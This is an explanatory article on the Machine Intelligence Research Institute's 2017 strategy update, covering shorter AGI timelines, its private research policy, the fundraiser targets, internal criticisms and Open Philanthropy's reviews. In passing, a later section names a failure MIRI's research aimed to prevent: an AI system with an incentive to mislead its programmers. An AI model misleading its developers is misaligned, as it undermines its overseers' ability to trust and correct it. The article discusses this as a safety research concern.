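# MIRI's 2017 strategy update, record fundraiser and cryptocurrency donations

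## MIRI's position in early 2017 and its new view of when AGI might arrive

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2017 its senior staff concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, was more likely to come soon than they had thought. MIRI began a research programme that it kept private, planned to hire quickly, and raised about $5.85 million, more than two and a half times the 2016 total. In its year-end appeal to donors, MIRI (2017) said its mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI technology has a positive impact on the world.

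Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute first planned to build a powerful AI itself, as fast as possible, but within a few years it had turned its attention to the dangers of such a system. It took its present name in 2013, as it shifted towards technical research.

By early 2017 MIRI had two research agendas. Agent Foundations, first published in 2014, is mathematical and concerns how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world should think and decide. "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS) followed in 2016 and covers systems that resemble present-day machine learning. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and $1.75 million in 2016. In 2016 it tried holding one fundraiser instead of its usual two, and 251 donors gave $589,248 against a goal of $750,000. Gifts in November and December made up the difference,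 bringing income for the year to $2.29 million, but staff had still spent the end of the year asking for money.

### The evidence for shorter timelines

MIRI made its change of mind public in April 2017 in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), a post on its blog. The writer was probably Rob Bensinger, who does communications at MIRI, because the writer had recently taken over much of the communications work of Nate Soares, the executive director. According to a footnote, Soares is responsible for the ideas, so it makes sense to read the post as his judgement, along with a rough average of staff views.

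"Timelines" are estimates of how long it will be until someone builds AGI, and "short" means soon. MIRI's senior staff had revised theirs since the previous strategy post, in August 2016. They gave four pieces of evidence and warned that the list was far from exhaustive.

Most of the list is about the effort going into AI. AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which MIRI expected to draw in more top talent. AGI had become a respectable idea. DeepMind, OpenAI and FAIR (Facebook's AI research group) all named it as their goal, and researchers seemed readier to think about general intelligence than they had been a few years before. Groups associated with AGI were also showing clearer signs of profitability. This evidence bears on how many people will work on AGI, and with how much money, but not on how much work remains. More money and talent will matter a great deal if the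 remaining work is mostly engineering, but they may not be enough if it requires an idea that nobody has had.

AlphaGo is the only item that bears on technical difficulty. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. MIRI did not regard AlphaGo as a large conceptual advance, and its argument depends on that being true. Within months, fairly general methods using a great deal of computing power had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best, and had met surprisingly few obstacles. If a game that relies so heavily on pattern recognition needed no big new idea, other human skills might need fewer than MIRI had assumed. The staff therefore lowered their estimate of how many breakthroughs were still to come.

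That is a real argument about difficulty, but it rests on a single case. Go has fixed rules, a visible board and a clear winner, and a program can play against itself as many times as its developers' computing budget allows. Most intellectual work has none of these features. Yann LeCun, then head of FAIR, thought it was simply wrong to read AlphaGo as significant progress towards general intelligence, so the leader of at least one group on MIRI's list disagreed with MIRI's reading. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions a back-and-forth with LeCun during a panel on technical safety that included Soares.

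Others saw less in the same few years of results. A news digest on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, relayed two such views. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Department of Defense, saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". The data scientist Sarah Constantin argued that deep learning had broken with the earlier trend in image and speech recognition, but not in strategy games or language processing. (The trend in language processing broke within a few years.) If Constantin was right about games, AlphaGo came roughly when growing computing power would have brought it anyway. That is compatible with MIRI's view that AlphaGo took no conceptual leap, but it gives less reason to change a forecast.

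### How large the shift was

MIRI reported no consensus among its researchers on when AGI might arrive. Their combined estimate was a "medium-to-high probability" that there would be no AGI by, for example, 2035. On average, research staff thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier.

MIRI gave no number with either statement. The wording would fit a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, or from 35 to 45 per cent, in the probability of AGI before 2035. In both cases MIRI would still have thought it more likely than not that there would be no AGI before then. Anyone who knows only that MIRI "shortened its timelines" in 2017 will probably imagine a larger change.

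People in the surrounding community seem to have been discussing earlier dates for AGI than the published average. Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and first author of the AAMLS agenda. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) recalled that another attendee at the Beneficial AI conference in Asilomar, California, in early 2017 mentioned a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AGI was 5 to 15 years away. By her account, the leaders of MIRI and of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected training organisation, also came to expect AGI sooner. One person noticed that his estimates kept getting shorter and decided to make the whole revision at once. This makes sense for someone who can predict which way their estimates will move, but it is risky if the people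 around them are causing the movement.

Fifteen years from 2017 is 2032, so the forecast from the researcher at Asilomar was considerably bolder than the one in MIRI's post. Both accounts can be true, since a staff average can hide a few people with much shorter estimates, and those people may have set strategy. Taylor was also writing from memory four years later.

### What MIRI did with the forecast

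MIRI drew two conclusions, and said that both would speed up changes it was already making. One concerned its relations with other groups. MIRI reasoned that if AGI came soon, few important newcomers would have time to appear, and the existing players would have more influence over the outcome. It therefore aimed its outreach at OpenAI and DeepMind, at other safety researchers such as the Future of Humanity Institute, and at funders, especially the Open Philanthropy Project. It wanted to exchange background views with them in detail, and it already had a joint research project with DeepMind. MIRI had been reducing its broad outreach to the AI community since 2016, when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and elsewhere, persuaded it that its time was better spent on people it already knew in those groups.

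MIRI also concluded that an early AGI would probably share many features with the machine learning of 2017, and that research that needed decades to pay off would come too late for it. Soares handed staff management to Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, and much of the communications work to a colleague so that he could do more research. MIRI also began looking for software engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning, and repeated the call in its *May 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

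This change of plan could make sense even if AGI is unlikely to arrive before 2035. A familiar argument in the field is that alignment work has diminishing returns. If AGI comes late, many more people will have worked on alignment by then, so an extra year of work does the most good if AGI comes early. Someone who accepts this will give early AGI more weight in their plans than its probability alone suggests. MIRI did not spell out this argument in April, but it explains how a moderate shift in belief could accompany a fairly thorough change of plan.

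The decision that critics would return to was about publication. MIRI planned to spend the year on new safety research directions, which it called very preliminary and exploratory, and to keep that work private through late 2017 at least. It would look at the question again in the autumn. (In November 2018 it explained a more general policy of keeping results internal by default.)

The main reason was that MIRI did not know whether the new work might also help people build AGI. If it did, publishing would bring AGI slightly closer and leave less time for alignment research. Privacy would also free researchers from having to think through the dangers of each new result as it came. The decision reflected a general norm MIRI supported, that a research group that can't tell whether a result would hasten AGI should lean towards withholding it unless it has strong reasons to share it. MIRI also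 mentioned the time it takes to write up results, though it admitted that the benefits of writing often outweigh the time spent.

The worry about hastening AGI gets stronger as timelines get shorter, since a small acceleration then removes a larger share of the remaining time. Saving researchers' attention is a reason that holds on any timeline. Neither reason required MIRI to have found anything dangerous, because uncertainty was enough. This made the policy easy to adopt and very hard for an outsider to argue with, since the best evidence on whether it was necessary was the research itself.

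Theoretical work continued publicly. For example, Taylor and two colleagues were studying a problem with Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data. Some of those programs might be agents with their own goals, and the researchers were looking for induction methods that would avoid this. But Soares, who gave numerical estimates of the progress he expected, predicted fewer new public results than in 2015 or 2016.

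### "No fire alarm"

Yudkowsky's *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), published in October, is more urgent than the dry April post. In its year-end request for donations, *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI referred readers to both for its new views.

Yudkowsky begins with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeps into a room. Students who are alone respond 75 per cent of the time, while those sitting among people who ignore the smoke mostly ignore it too. He argues that people fear looking foolish more than wasting effort, so they check how others are reacting before they act. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since nearly all alarms are false, but it solves this problem because everybody hears it, knows that everybody else has heard it, and can leave without embarrassment.

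Yudkowsky argues that there will be no such signal for AGI. Important technologies have often seemed decades away five years before they arrived, even to the people building them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Experts would therefore be calm whether AGI were five years away or fifty, so their calm is not evidence that it is far off. In the passage MIRI chose for its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he concludes that people who will not act without a signal will, at best, act too late to help much. Some people reply that AGI is too distant for useful work now. Yudkowsky points them to three technical agendas, two of them MIRI's own, as examples of work that people can do today.

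The essay criticizes the habit of treating a lack of alarm as reassurance. It does not argue that AGI is near, and it adds nothing to the four pieces of evidence in the April post.

Within days, a reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* objected on the discussion site MetaFilter that AI has had the opposite problem, having been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. The objection is brief but has merit. Yudkowsky's examples are technologies that did arrive, viewed from just before their arrival. A list of technologies that experts expected too early would also be long, and a good part of it would come from AI. If experts err in both directions, the historical cases support little more than wide uncertainty. Yudkowsky could grant all this and still hold that starting too early wastes some effort while starting too late may be fatal. But his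 case would then rest on the stakes, with little support from historical examples such as the Wright brothers.

### Taylor's criticisms and the replies

Taylor disagreed with MIRI's leaders about when AGI was likely to arrive, and after leaving she wrote about timelines and secrecy at length. Her 2019 essay, which had the word "scam" in its title, argued that people who predict early success raise more money. For example, the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that a human brain would be simulated within ten years, and the project went on to get €1.3 billion from the European Union, though by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. Taylor argued that fear of rivals adds to the incentive, because if others will build AGI soon and carelessly, "we" must have the resources to build it first. And if strategy is too dangerous to discuss in public, outsiders can't test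 any of these claims. She barely addressed the technical case for short timelines.

The replies were mixed. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and thought one could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. Another commenter listed Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks as eminent researchers who had publicly said AGI was far away, and saw hype as the threat to researchers' reputations and funding. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought it was reasonable to suspect technology executives of inflating their forecasts but unreasonable to demand open discussion of technology that could be dangerous.

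Someone else in the discussion proposed a compromise in which a person with private reasons would still publish a probability distribution, give the reasons that are safe to share, and estimate how much of the case is missing. MIRI could have done this in April 2017 with little apparent downside, but it published four reasons and no distribution.

The incentive argument seems weak as a criticism of that post, because an institute trying to frighten its donors would probably not have told them that AGI might well not arrive by 2035. The scepticism around the essay has also held up poorly. Six years later, one participant wrote of having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical importance, and granted that the boosters, whatever their motives, had been right about the direction.

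Taylor's account of secrecy inside MIRI is harder to set aside, because she was there. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she writes that she and other researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, since anyone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who would connect people with similar projects. She also says that she wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, but was discouraged on the grounds that serious discussion of the question in the community would bring AI closer. Taylor connected this atmosphere with a severe mental-health crisis she had in autumn 2017. Much of the long argument that followed her post was about the causes of that crisis and has little bearing on the forecast.

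Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood on several specific claims, and that their conversations before she left had regularly gone wrong in the same way. Two months later, in the comments on her second essay, he called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He remembered the rule about projects growing out of the researchers' own difficulties rather than an order. Various researchers wanted to do closed work but kept debating how much to hide (results, directions, even the names of participants), until he told them to come to him if they were having trouble. Taylor remembered hearing the policy announced from above at a meeting and objecting to it, but she acknowledged that the policy might have changed afterwards.

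Another commenter noted that such rules are normal in military and intelligence work, where people may not even admit that a project exists. Taylor replied that the rule hid only who was and wasn't on a secret project, from which a rival would learn almost nothing about AI, and that MIRI could have protected everything that mattered by letting people say "I'm on a secret project" and no more. This seems right about the rule, but it doesn't address the reasons MIRI gave in April for withholding results.

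Taylor and Soares remembered one of their disputes over timelines differently. In Taylor's *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Soares tells her that the pieces needed for AGI are probably already out there, declines to say more because it would be dangerous, and encourages her to work it out for herself. Soares remembered her maintaining that AGI would not come in their lifetimes. He had answered that a confident claim of long timelines requires positive knowledge, and then, in exasperation, that for all anyone knew the missing insights were already in print, waiting to be assembled. He had not meant that this was likely. Taylor added his correction to her essay and said that her reading had been reasonable at the time. If Soares's memory is accurate, he was making the same argument as the "fire alarm" essay, that you may not assume AGI is far off when nobody can rule out that it is near.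 A listener who knew that colleagues had secrets could easily have taken his remark about the missing insights as a hint that somebody knew it was true.

Taylor's broadest complaint in that essay is that MIRI asked a lot of both donors and staff on the strength of extraordinary claims, while withholding the information they needed to judge those claims and to judge whether the secrecy was justified. Some readers who disagreed with her about timelines still thought she had noticed something. One of them, who considered fairly short timelines justified overall, felt that MIRI had changed substantially around 2017 and had lost something important. The April post had at least told donors openly that part of the work would be private, and why. But donors could not see that work, so they had to decide whether to pay for it based on MIRI's earlier papers and their trust in the people doing it.

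## The growth plan and how the fundraising targets were set

On 1 December 2017 MIRI opened its annual fundraiser with a plan to hire about ten new research staff over the next two years, most of them software engineers. If the hiring went as expected, MIRI would spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, up from roughly $1.9 million in 2017. It called these forecasts highly uncertain, mainly because it did not know how quickly it could find people.

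MIRI had given donors a more modest plan in autumn 2016, when it had seven technical researchers and seven contractors. It meant to grow to between 13 and 17 technical staff, at a cost of $3–4 million a year, and would probably stop growing if it got there with two years of spending in reserve. By December 2017 it expected to pass that level, and much sooner than it had planned. Ten hires would roughly double the research staff, which implies growth from about ten to about twenty. MIRI now thought the amount it could spend well would rise in proportion to the number of researchers it could add.

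MIRI's budget was due to grow less than its team, and the forecast looks low for the people it wanted to hire. Spending was due to rise by $700,000 between 2018 and 2019. If the ten hires arrived at an even pace, MIRI would have about five more people on average in 2019 than in 2018, which allows roughly $140,000 a year for each, including overheads. That is not much for an experienced programmer in the Bay Area, and MIRI said it was generally happy to pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed.

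MIRI expected engineers to be easier to find than the theorists it had hired before. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), Agent Foundations had required people who could work with little direction and who had almost the same "research taste" as the existing team, meaning a sense of which problems are worth pursuing. MIRI could relax these requirements somewhat for the newer research, because it involved more programming and each step gave a better idea of what to try next. A good engineer could build an experiment that somebody else had thought of.

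If a few senior researchers supplied most of the ideas for the engineers to work on, the tenth engineer would add less than the first, and useful spending would stop rising in proportion to headcount. MIRI did not estimate how many engineers one researcher could keep busy, but it warned donors that most of the things it tried would not work.

MIRI had wanted a second line of research for some years. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) listed what the institute could do at five levels of funding. It would begin building a separate team to approach alignment from another angle only at the highest level, $6 million. In 2017, MIRI began exploring new directions without a separate team, on a budget of about $2 million. Its changed forecasts seem to have influenced this decision more than funding did.

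### Staff changes in 2017

In April, MIRI expected to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million that year, with $2.25 million as its best guess. It had just hired two research fellows, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) listed four new full-time researchers, those two plus Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, but also announced that Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor had left. By the autumn of 2016, Demski had already agreed to join, which suggests that MIRI's hiring could be slow.

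The first engineers joined later in the year. Jesse Liptrap had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent four years working on Google's Knowledge Graph, the database of facts behind its search results. Nick Tarleton had been lead architect at the search startup Quixey. MIRI also ran a summer programme to train research engineers and hired one of the participants.

In December MIRI blamed higher staff turnover for spending less than it had budgeted in April. Its review of the year was more specific: the largest gap arose because the researchers working on AAMLS, the agenda on systems resembling present-day machine learning, had moved on to other projects. They left on good terms, according to MIRI, which then reduced its work on AAMLS because it had found the problems less obviously tractable than its other research. (Spending for the year came in just under $2.1 million, so the shortfall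 was smaller than it had looked in December.)

Ten hires would double MIRI's team of about ten only if almost nobody left. If two people left each year, as Taylor and LaVictoire did in 2017, ten hires would bring the team to about 16, which is within the old range of 13 to 17.

### The three targets

MIRI set its targets by asking how fast it could grow and still begin 2019 with 18 months of runway (the time it could operate on its reserves). It had aimed for 12 months in earlier years, but thought a larger organisation needed more.

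At the basic target of $625,000, MIRI could hire as planned in 2018 but would probably have to slow or stop hiring in 2019. At $850,000, it could carry out the full two-year plan. At $1.25 million, it could pay higher salaries or, if hiring went better than expected, add people about twice as quickly. With ten times its usual funding, it could offer well-paid trial periods and recruit more widely. Once more money could no longer speed up hiring, it would probably start separate initiatives on AI risk.

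MIRI did not publish the whole calculation, but it gave enough figures to reconstruct the middle target:

1. MIRI's reserves, plus the $1.25 million that the Open Philanthropy Project was due to pay in 2018, would leave about 9 months of runway at the start of 2019. It wanted 18, so it was 9 months short.
2. Nine months of spending at $3.5 million a year is about $2.63 million.
3. MIRI expected a third of its donations between December 2017 and the start of 2019 to come from this fundraiser. A third of $2.63 million is about $875,000, close to the middle target of $850,000.

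MIRI arrived at the one-third share by assuming that its next fundraiser would raise about as much as this one, and that gifts outside the fundraisers would total about the same amount. It said this roughly matched its experience, leaving aside expected grants and large surprise gifts.

By the same method, if MIRI hired at the planned pace, it would start 2019 with about 15 months of runway after meeting the basic target, 18 after the middle one and 22 after the highest. Donors who read that $625,000 would pay for growth in 2018 "but not in 2019" might have imagined a much larger gap than two or three months of reserves.

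Small changes in the assumptions change the answer a lot. In 2016 MIRI expected its fundraiser to bring in four fifths of the year's donations. On that assumption, this fundraiser's share of the total would be about 44 per cent. But MIRI actually received about twice as much outside its 2016 fundraiser as within it, even excluding Open Philanthropy's $500,000. On that pattern, the share would be a quarter.

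The pace of hiring matters as much. Faster hiring uses up reserves in 2018 and raises the monthly costs that reserves have to cover in 2019. The estimates below are also reconstructions, and those for hiring use $140,000 per person per year.

| Assumption changed | Needed from the 2017 fundraiser |
|---|---|
| None (one third of donations, ten hires in two years) | $875,000 |
| Fundraisers bring in four fifths of each year's donations | $1.17 million |
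| Gifts outside the fundraiser are twice as large as those in it | $660,000 |
| All ten hires arrive during 2018 | $1.17 million |
| Only five hires in two years | $550,000 |

The estimates run from below the basic target to nearly the highest one, so the three targets are better read as a range of guesses about one uncertain number. The estimate for ten hires in a single year is about $1.25 million, which fits MIRI's description of its highest target.

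All three targets were cautious because MIRI seems to have counted only money it would have by the start of 2019, which leaves out the last payment of Open Philanthropy's three-year grant. That payment would cover about four more months. If MIRI had counted it, the middle target would have been about $460,000, lower than the basic target it set.

### Windfalls and the advice to donors

MIRI also left large surprise gifts out of its forecast because it thought relying on them was unwise. Its reserves included windfalls it had already received, but it assumed there would be no more. This makes sense for an employer, which may have to lay people off if a gift it counted on doesn't arrive, but can save an unexpected gift until it finds someone to hire.

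A forecast that leaves out windfalls is less helpful to a donor who wants to know how much difference another thousand dollars will make. MIRI received windfalls fairly often, so such a forecast will usually be too low, even though nobody could have predicted any one gift. One cryptocurrency donation made up a third of MIRI's contributions in 2013, and an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave $1.01 million in 2017. MIRI (2024) reported that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, partly thanks to major support in 2020 and 2021.

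A year later, MIRI adopted a rule of raising enough each year to pay for the next year's ordinary spending (MIRI 2018). By that standard, it had no gap to fill in December 2017, because it had already raised about $3.16 million that year and expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018. Without the $1.01 million gift, it would have been about $650,000 short.

During the fundraiser, MIRI told donors that because its runway was longer than usual, this might be a better year than most for long-time supporters to consider other projects that had been waiting for money. It added that it did not know of anywhere an extra dollar would do more good than at MIRI, and that the fundraiser's result would affect how fast it grew. These statements are compatible, but a donor could use them to justify giving either to MIRI or elsewhere.

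Some donors thought MIRI was being too modest. In *Another take with more links*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2017) announced a $10,000 gift and argued that MIRI could make good use of far more money than it had. He disclosed that he was friends with several people at MIRI and relied partly on private information he could not share. He thought a small donor's money mattered less than the signal it sent, and his post was largely a way of vouching for people he knew. The next newsletter from MIRI (2018) listed similar recommendations from other bloggers and two Open Philanthropy staff members.

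### The argument for the research

The appeal ended with MIRI's "strategic background". MIRI began with the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome was most likely to come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do now.

The outcome MIRI wanted was a good long-run future for all sentient beings. It thought that nobody yet knew what this would look like, and that anyone who rushed to fix one version in place would make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity would therefore need a stable period in which to work it out. That period can't begin while AGI might cause a catastrophe within a few decades, so somebody must first end this "acute risk period". MIRI expected this to require new technology, and thought the most likely way to get it in time was to have an early AGI carry out a few scientific and engineering tasks. It called this system a "minimal aligned AGI".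 The system would have only the capabilities those tasks require, because every extra capability makes alignment harder.

A project building such a system would need tight security, trustworthy leadership and enough of a lead over its rivals to spend time on safety. Its developers would also have to understand which problem each part of the system was solving, and why the parts were safe together. MIRI believed that most approaches to AGI would not permit this without years of delay, so leading developers had to steer towards suitable designs early. It hoped to find out what makes a design easier to align by studying gaps in the existing understanding of reasoning and decision-making, and to share its findings with those developers.

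At least four readers misunderstood parts of this, and MIRI's Rob Bensinger answered them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. Some thought the whole chain was MIRI's own plan, but it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI was not trying to build AGI. Others read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was recommending only minimal safety work. Bensinger explained that developers should make the system as safe as they can while keeping its capabilities to a minimum, and that it should still fail safely if it turns out much smarter than they intended.

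One commenter on his post doubted that a minimal AGI was possible. The commenter argued that a calculator is hopeless until its builder understands arithmetic, and then it can be perfect. If intelligence also has a simple underlying algorithm, the first working system might be extremely capable, with no weaker version to stop at.

Much also depends on the claim that AGI will come before any other technology that could end the acute risk period, and that a single project can use it for that purpose. MIRI stated this as an expectation, with little argument. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single rational agent with goals, and pointed out that the systems people were developing were quite unlike minds. If advanced abilities arrive as many separate systems spread over many companies, one careful project may never be far enough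 ahead to act alone. MIRI could answer that a system limited to a few tasks is already fairly different from the agent Drexler criticised, but its strategy would still need one project to have a long lead.

The requirement for an adequate project looks like the weakest part of the chain. MIRI said in the appeal that no existing project met all its conditions. Yudkowsky was blunter in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI published in 2022. He wrote that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had "literally zero projects" to join. He thought DeepMind might become adequate if it closed off its research, greatly improved its security and acquired a much deeper understanding of alignment. To gain that understanding, he wrote, a project would essentially have to trust him or Soares, or possibly the alignment researcher Paul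 Christiano.

Yudkowsky also expected the people who controlled the first such AGI to hold a veto over what anyone else did with AGI. His standards for leadership were so strict partly because he saw how dangerous this would be with the wrong people in charge. But the rest of the world would have little reason to accept a veto held by a small, secretive group, however high its standards. Yudkowsky later lost hope in this part of the plan for a different reason. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says that even a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building a dangerous AGI within a few months or years, and that he sees "no obvious winnable position".

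Donors were ultimately paying for MIRI's research, and some people doubted its quality and relevance. In the comments on MIRI's 2016 appeal, Gregory Lewis argued that the experts Open Philanthropy consulted had found the work unimpressive, and that MIRI's assurances did not easily justify a budget of $2 million a year. He bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable and lost, and the winner gave the money to MIRI. Open Philanthropy had only partly changed its mind. Its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research on balance, but it saw a much stronger case that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, and it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

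MIRI was also doing less work on AAMLS, even though it forecast that an early AGI would resemble the machine learning of 2017 and AAMLS was the agenda best suited to that case. MIRI may have intended its new, private research to fill the gap. By 2024 MIRI thought it very unlikely that the alignment field as a whole would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

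## Where the money came from: Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency holders

In 2017 MIRI raised $5,849,500 from 745 contributors, 38 per cent more people than in 2016. Six sources gave two thirds of the money.

| Source | Amount | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 | 21% |
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | $1,010,000 | 17% |
| Vitalik Buterin, inventor of Ethereum | $764,970 | 13% |
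| Christian Calderon, Bitcoin investor | $367,575 | 6% |
| Three professional poker players | $295,899 | 5% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $200,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else | about $1,960,000 | 34% |

MIRI's income was about $3.56 million higher in 2017 than in 2016. Open Philanthropy's larger payment accounts for $750,000 of the rise, and cryptocurrency accounts for most of the rest. Excluding both sources, MIRI raised roughly $2.15 million, compared with about $1.79 million in 2016 from everyone except Open Philanthropy, including any gifts of cryptocurrency. Ordinary donations grew by about a fifth, which is healthy for a small charity but would not have broken the record by much.

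### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

Open Philanthropy is a San Francisco funder that draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Before making its first grant to MIRI in 2016, it reviewed five papers and results that MIRI considered especially noteworthy. It asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what another hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have worked on.

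All five belonged to what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the core of the Agent Foundations agenda. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. The fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

Two of four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make advanced AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

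Those impressions were mostly unfavourable. Reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on proof-checking software, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That view became more awkward for MIRI in April 2017, when it told supporters that an early AGI would probably resemble the machine learning of the time.

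MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not it had made progress. If that is right, the bad reviews are weak evidence. But a group that had made no progress could make the same prediction, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to measure progress.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose $500,000 because that best signalled its attitude. It expected to give similar sums to strong academic groups.

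Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money mostly concerned things other than the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were discussing it, and had helped other researchers get started. Few people were qualified to judge its research, so the reviewers might be wrong. Its new machine learning agenda might also turn out better. But Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment. It also worried that only one staff member had much hands-on experience of machine learning. That was Jessica Taylor, who left the following year.

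### Dewey's critique and Soares's reply

Dewey set out his own view of highly reliable agent design in 2017, a few months before the second grant. He reconstructed MIRI's argument in its most persuasive form. According to this argument, advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. Developers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should work out that account first.

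Dewey accepted much of this, including MIRI's complaints about existing formal theories. But he had found no case where a complete formal description of an AI system had helped anyone fix, explain or design a real one. Theories close to MIRI's work, such as Solomonoff induction, had not been applied that way. He also thought more AI researchers who cared about safety would be enthusiastic about the research if it were very promising.

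He did not always treat experts' indifference as decisive. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication for the fact that few professional philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers who had studied that work seriously had persuaded him of its value, and he had no comparable evidence for the rest of the research.

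Dewey preferred instead to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Even a vague model of human judgement would be enough for such a system to predict that its users would not approve of being killed, and it could check with them in uncertain cases. Dewey thought this approach suited existing machine learning and would depend less on researchers foreseeing every important problem.

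Dewey put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's research would significantly help developers build aligned AI at about 20 per cent if there were little other alignment research, and about 10 per cent in practice. A 10 per cent chance of helping to avert a catastrophe is worth a lot of money, and he was excited to support some of the work because few other funders would. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that work, and was ambivalent about paying for more.

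Soares broadly accepted Dewey's summary but thought it made the research sound like an attempt to prevent every small error. He did not expect AGI software to be free of bugs or proven safe, and thought a seriously flawed design would most likely just not work. He worried about early choices that look small but make a system very hard to align later. For example, the designers of the programming language C chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and that choice was still causing security flaws decades later.

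Soares also argued that basic theory has a good record in computing, citing Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Bayesian probability. He expected a theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in roughly the way Bayesian reasoning is in machine learning. When Dewey asked which failures a particular topic would prevent, MIRI answered that it had many specific failures in mind, such as a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers, and that it expected better general understanding to help with many of them at once.

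This is a reasonable defence of basic research, but it makes the research very hard to grade, because a funder can't pick one failure and check whether MIRI has made it less likely. Bayesian reasoning is a good example of useful theory, but it isn't the complete description of a working AI system that Dewey had looked for. Soares's reply, which he described as quick and partial, did not address the alternative of learning from people. Developers have since relied heavily on human examples and feedback to train language models. Dewey therefore picked the more influential approach, although its popularity doesn't show that it will keep much more capable systems safe. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still described MIRI's approach as one of the most controversial and ambitious in the field.

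### The 2017 grant and the weight of one review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years as a general support grant, which MIRI could spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the decision largely to two changes. A machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", and Open Philanthropy was less worried that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement, because by then it had made several others in AI safety.

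"Logical Induction", a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70 per cent. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. Many properties of good reasoning follow from this condition. For example, the probabilities settle over time and become consistent with one another. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, so the result matters mainly as a precise account of what it means to reason well about a statement before a proof is available.

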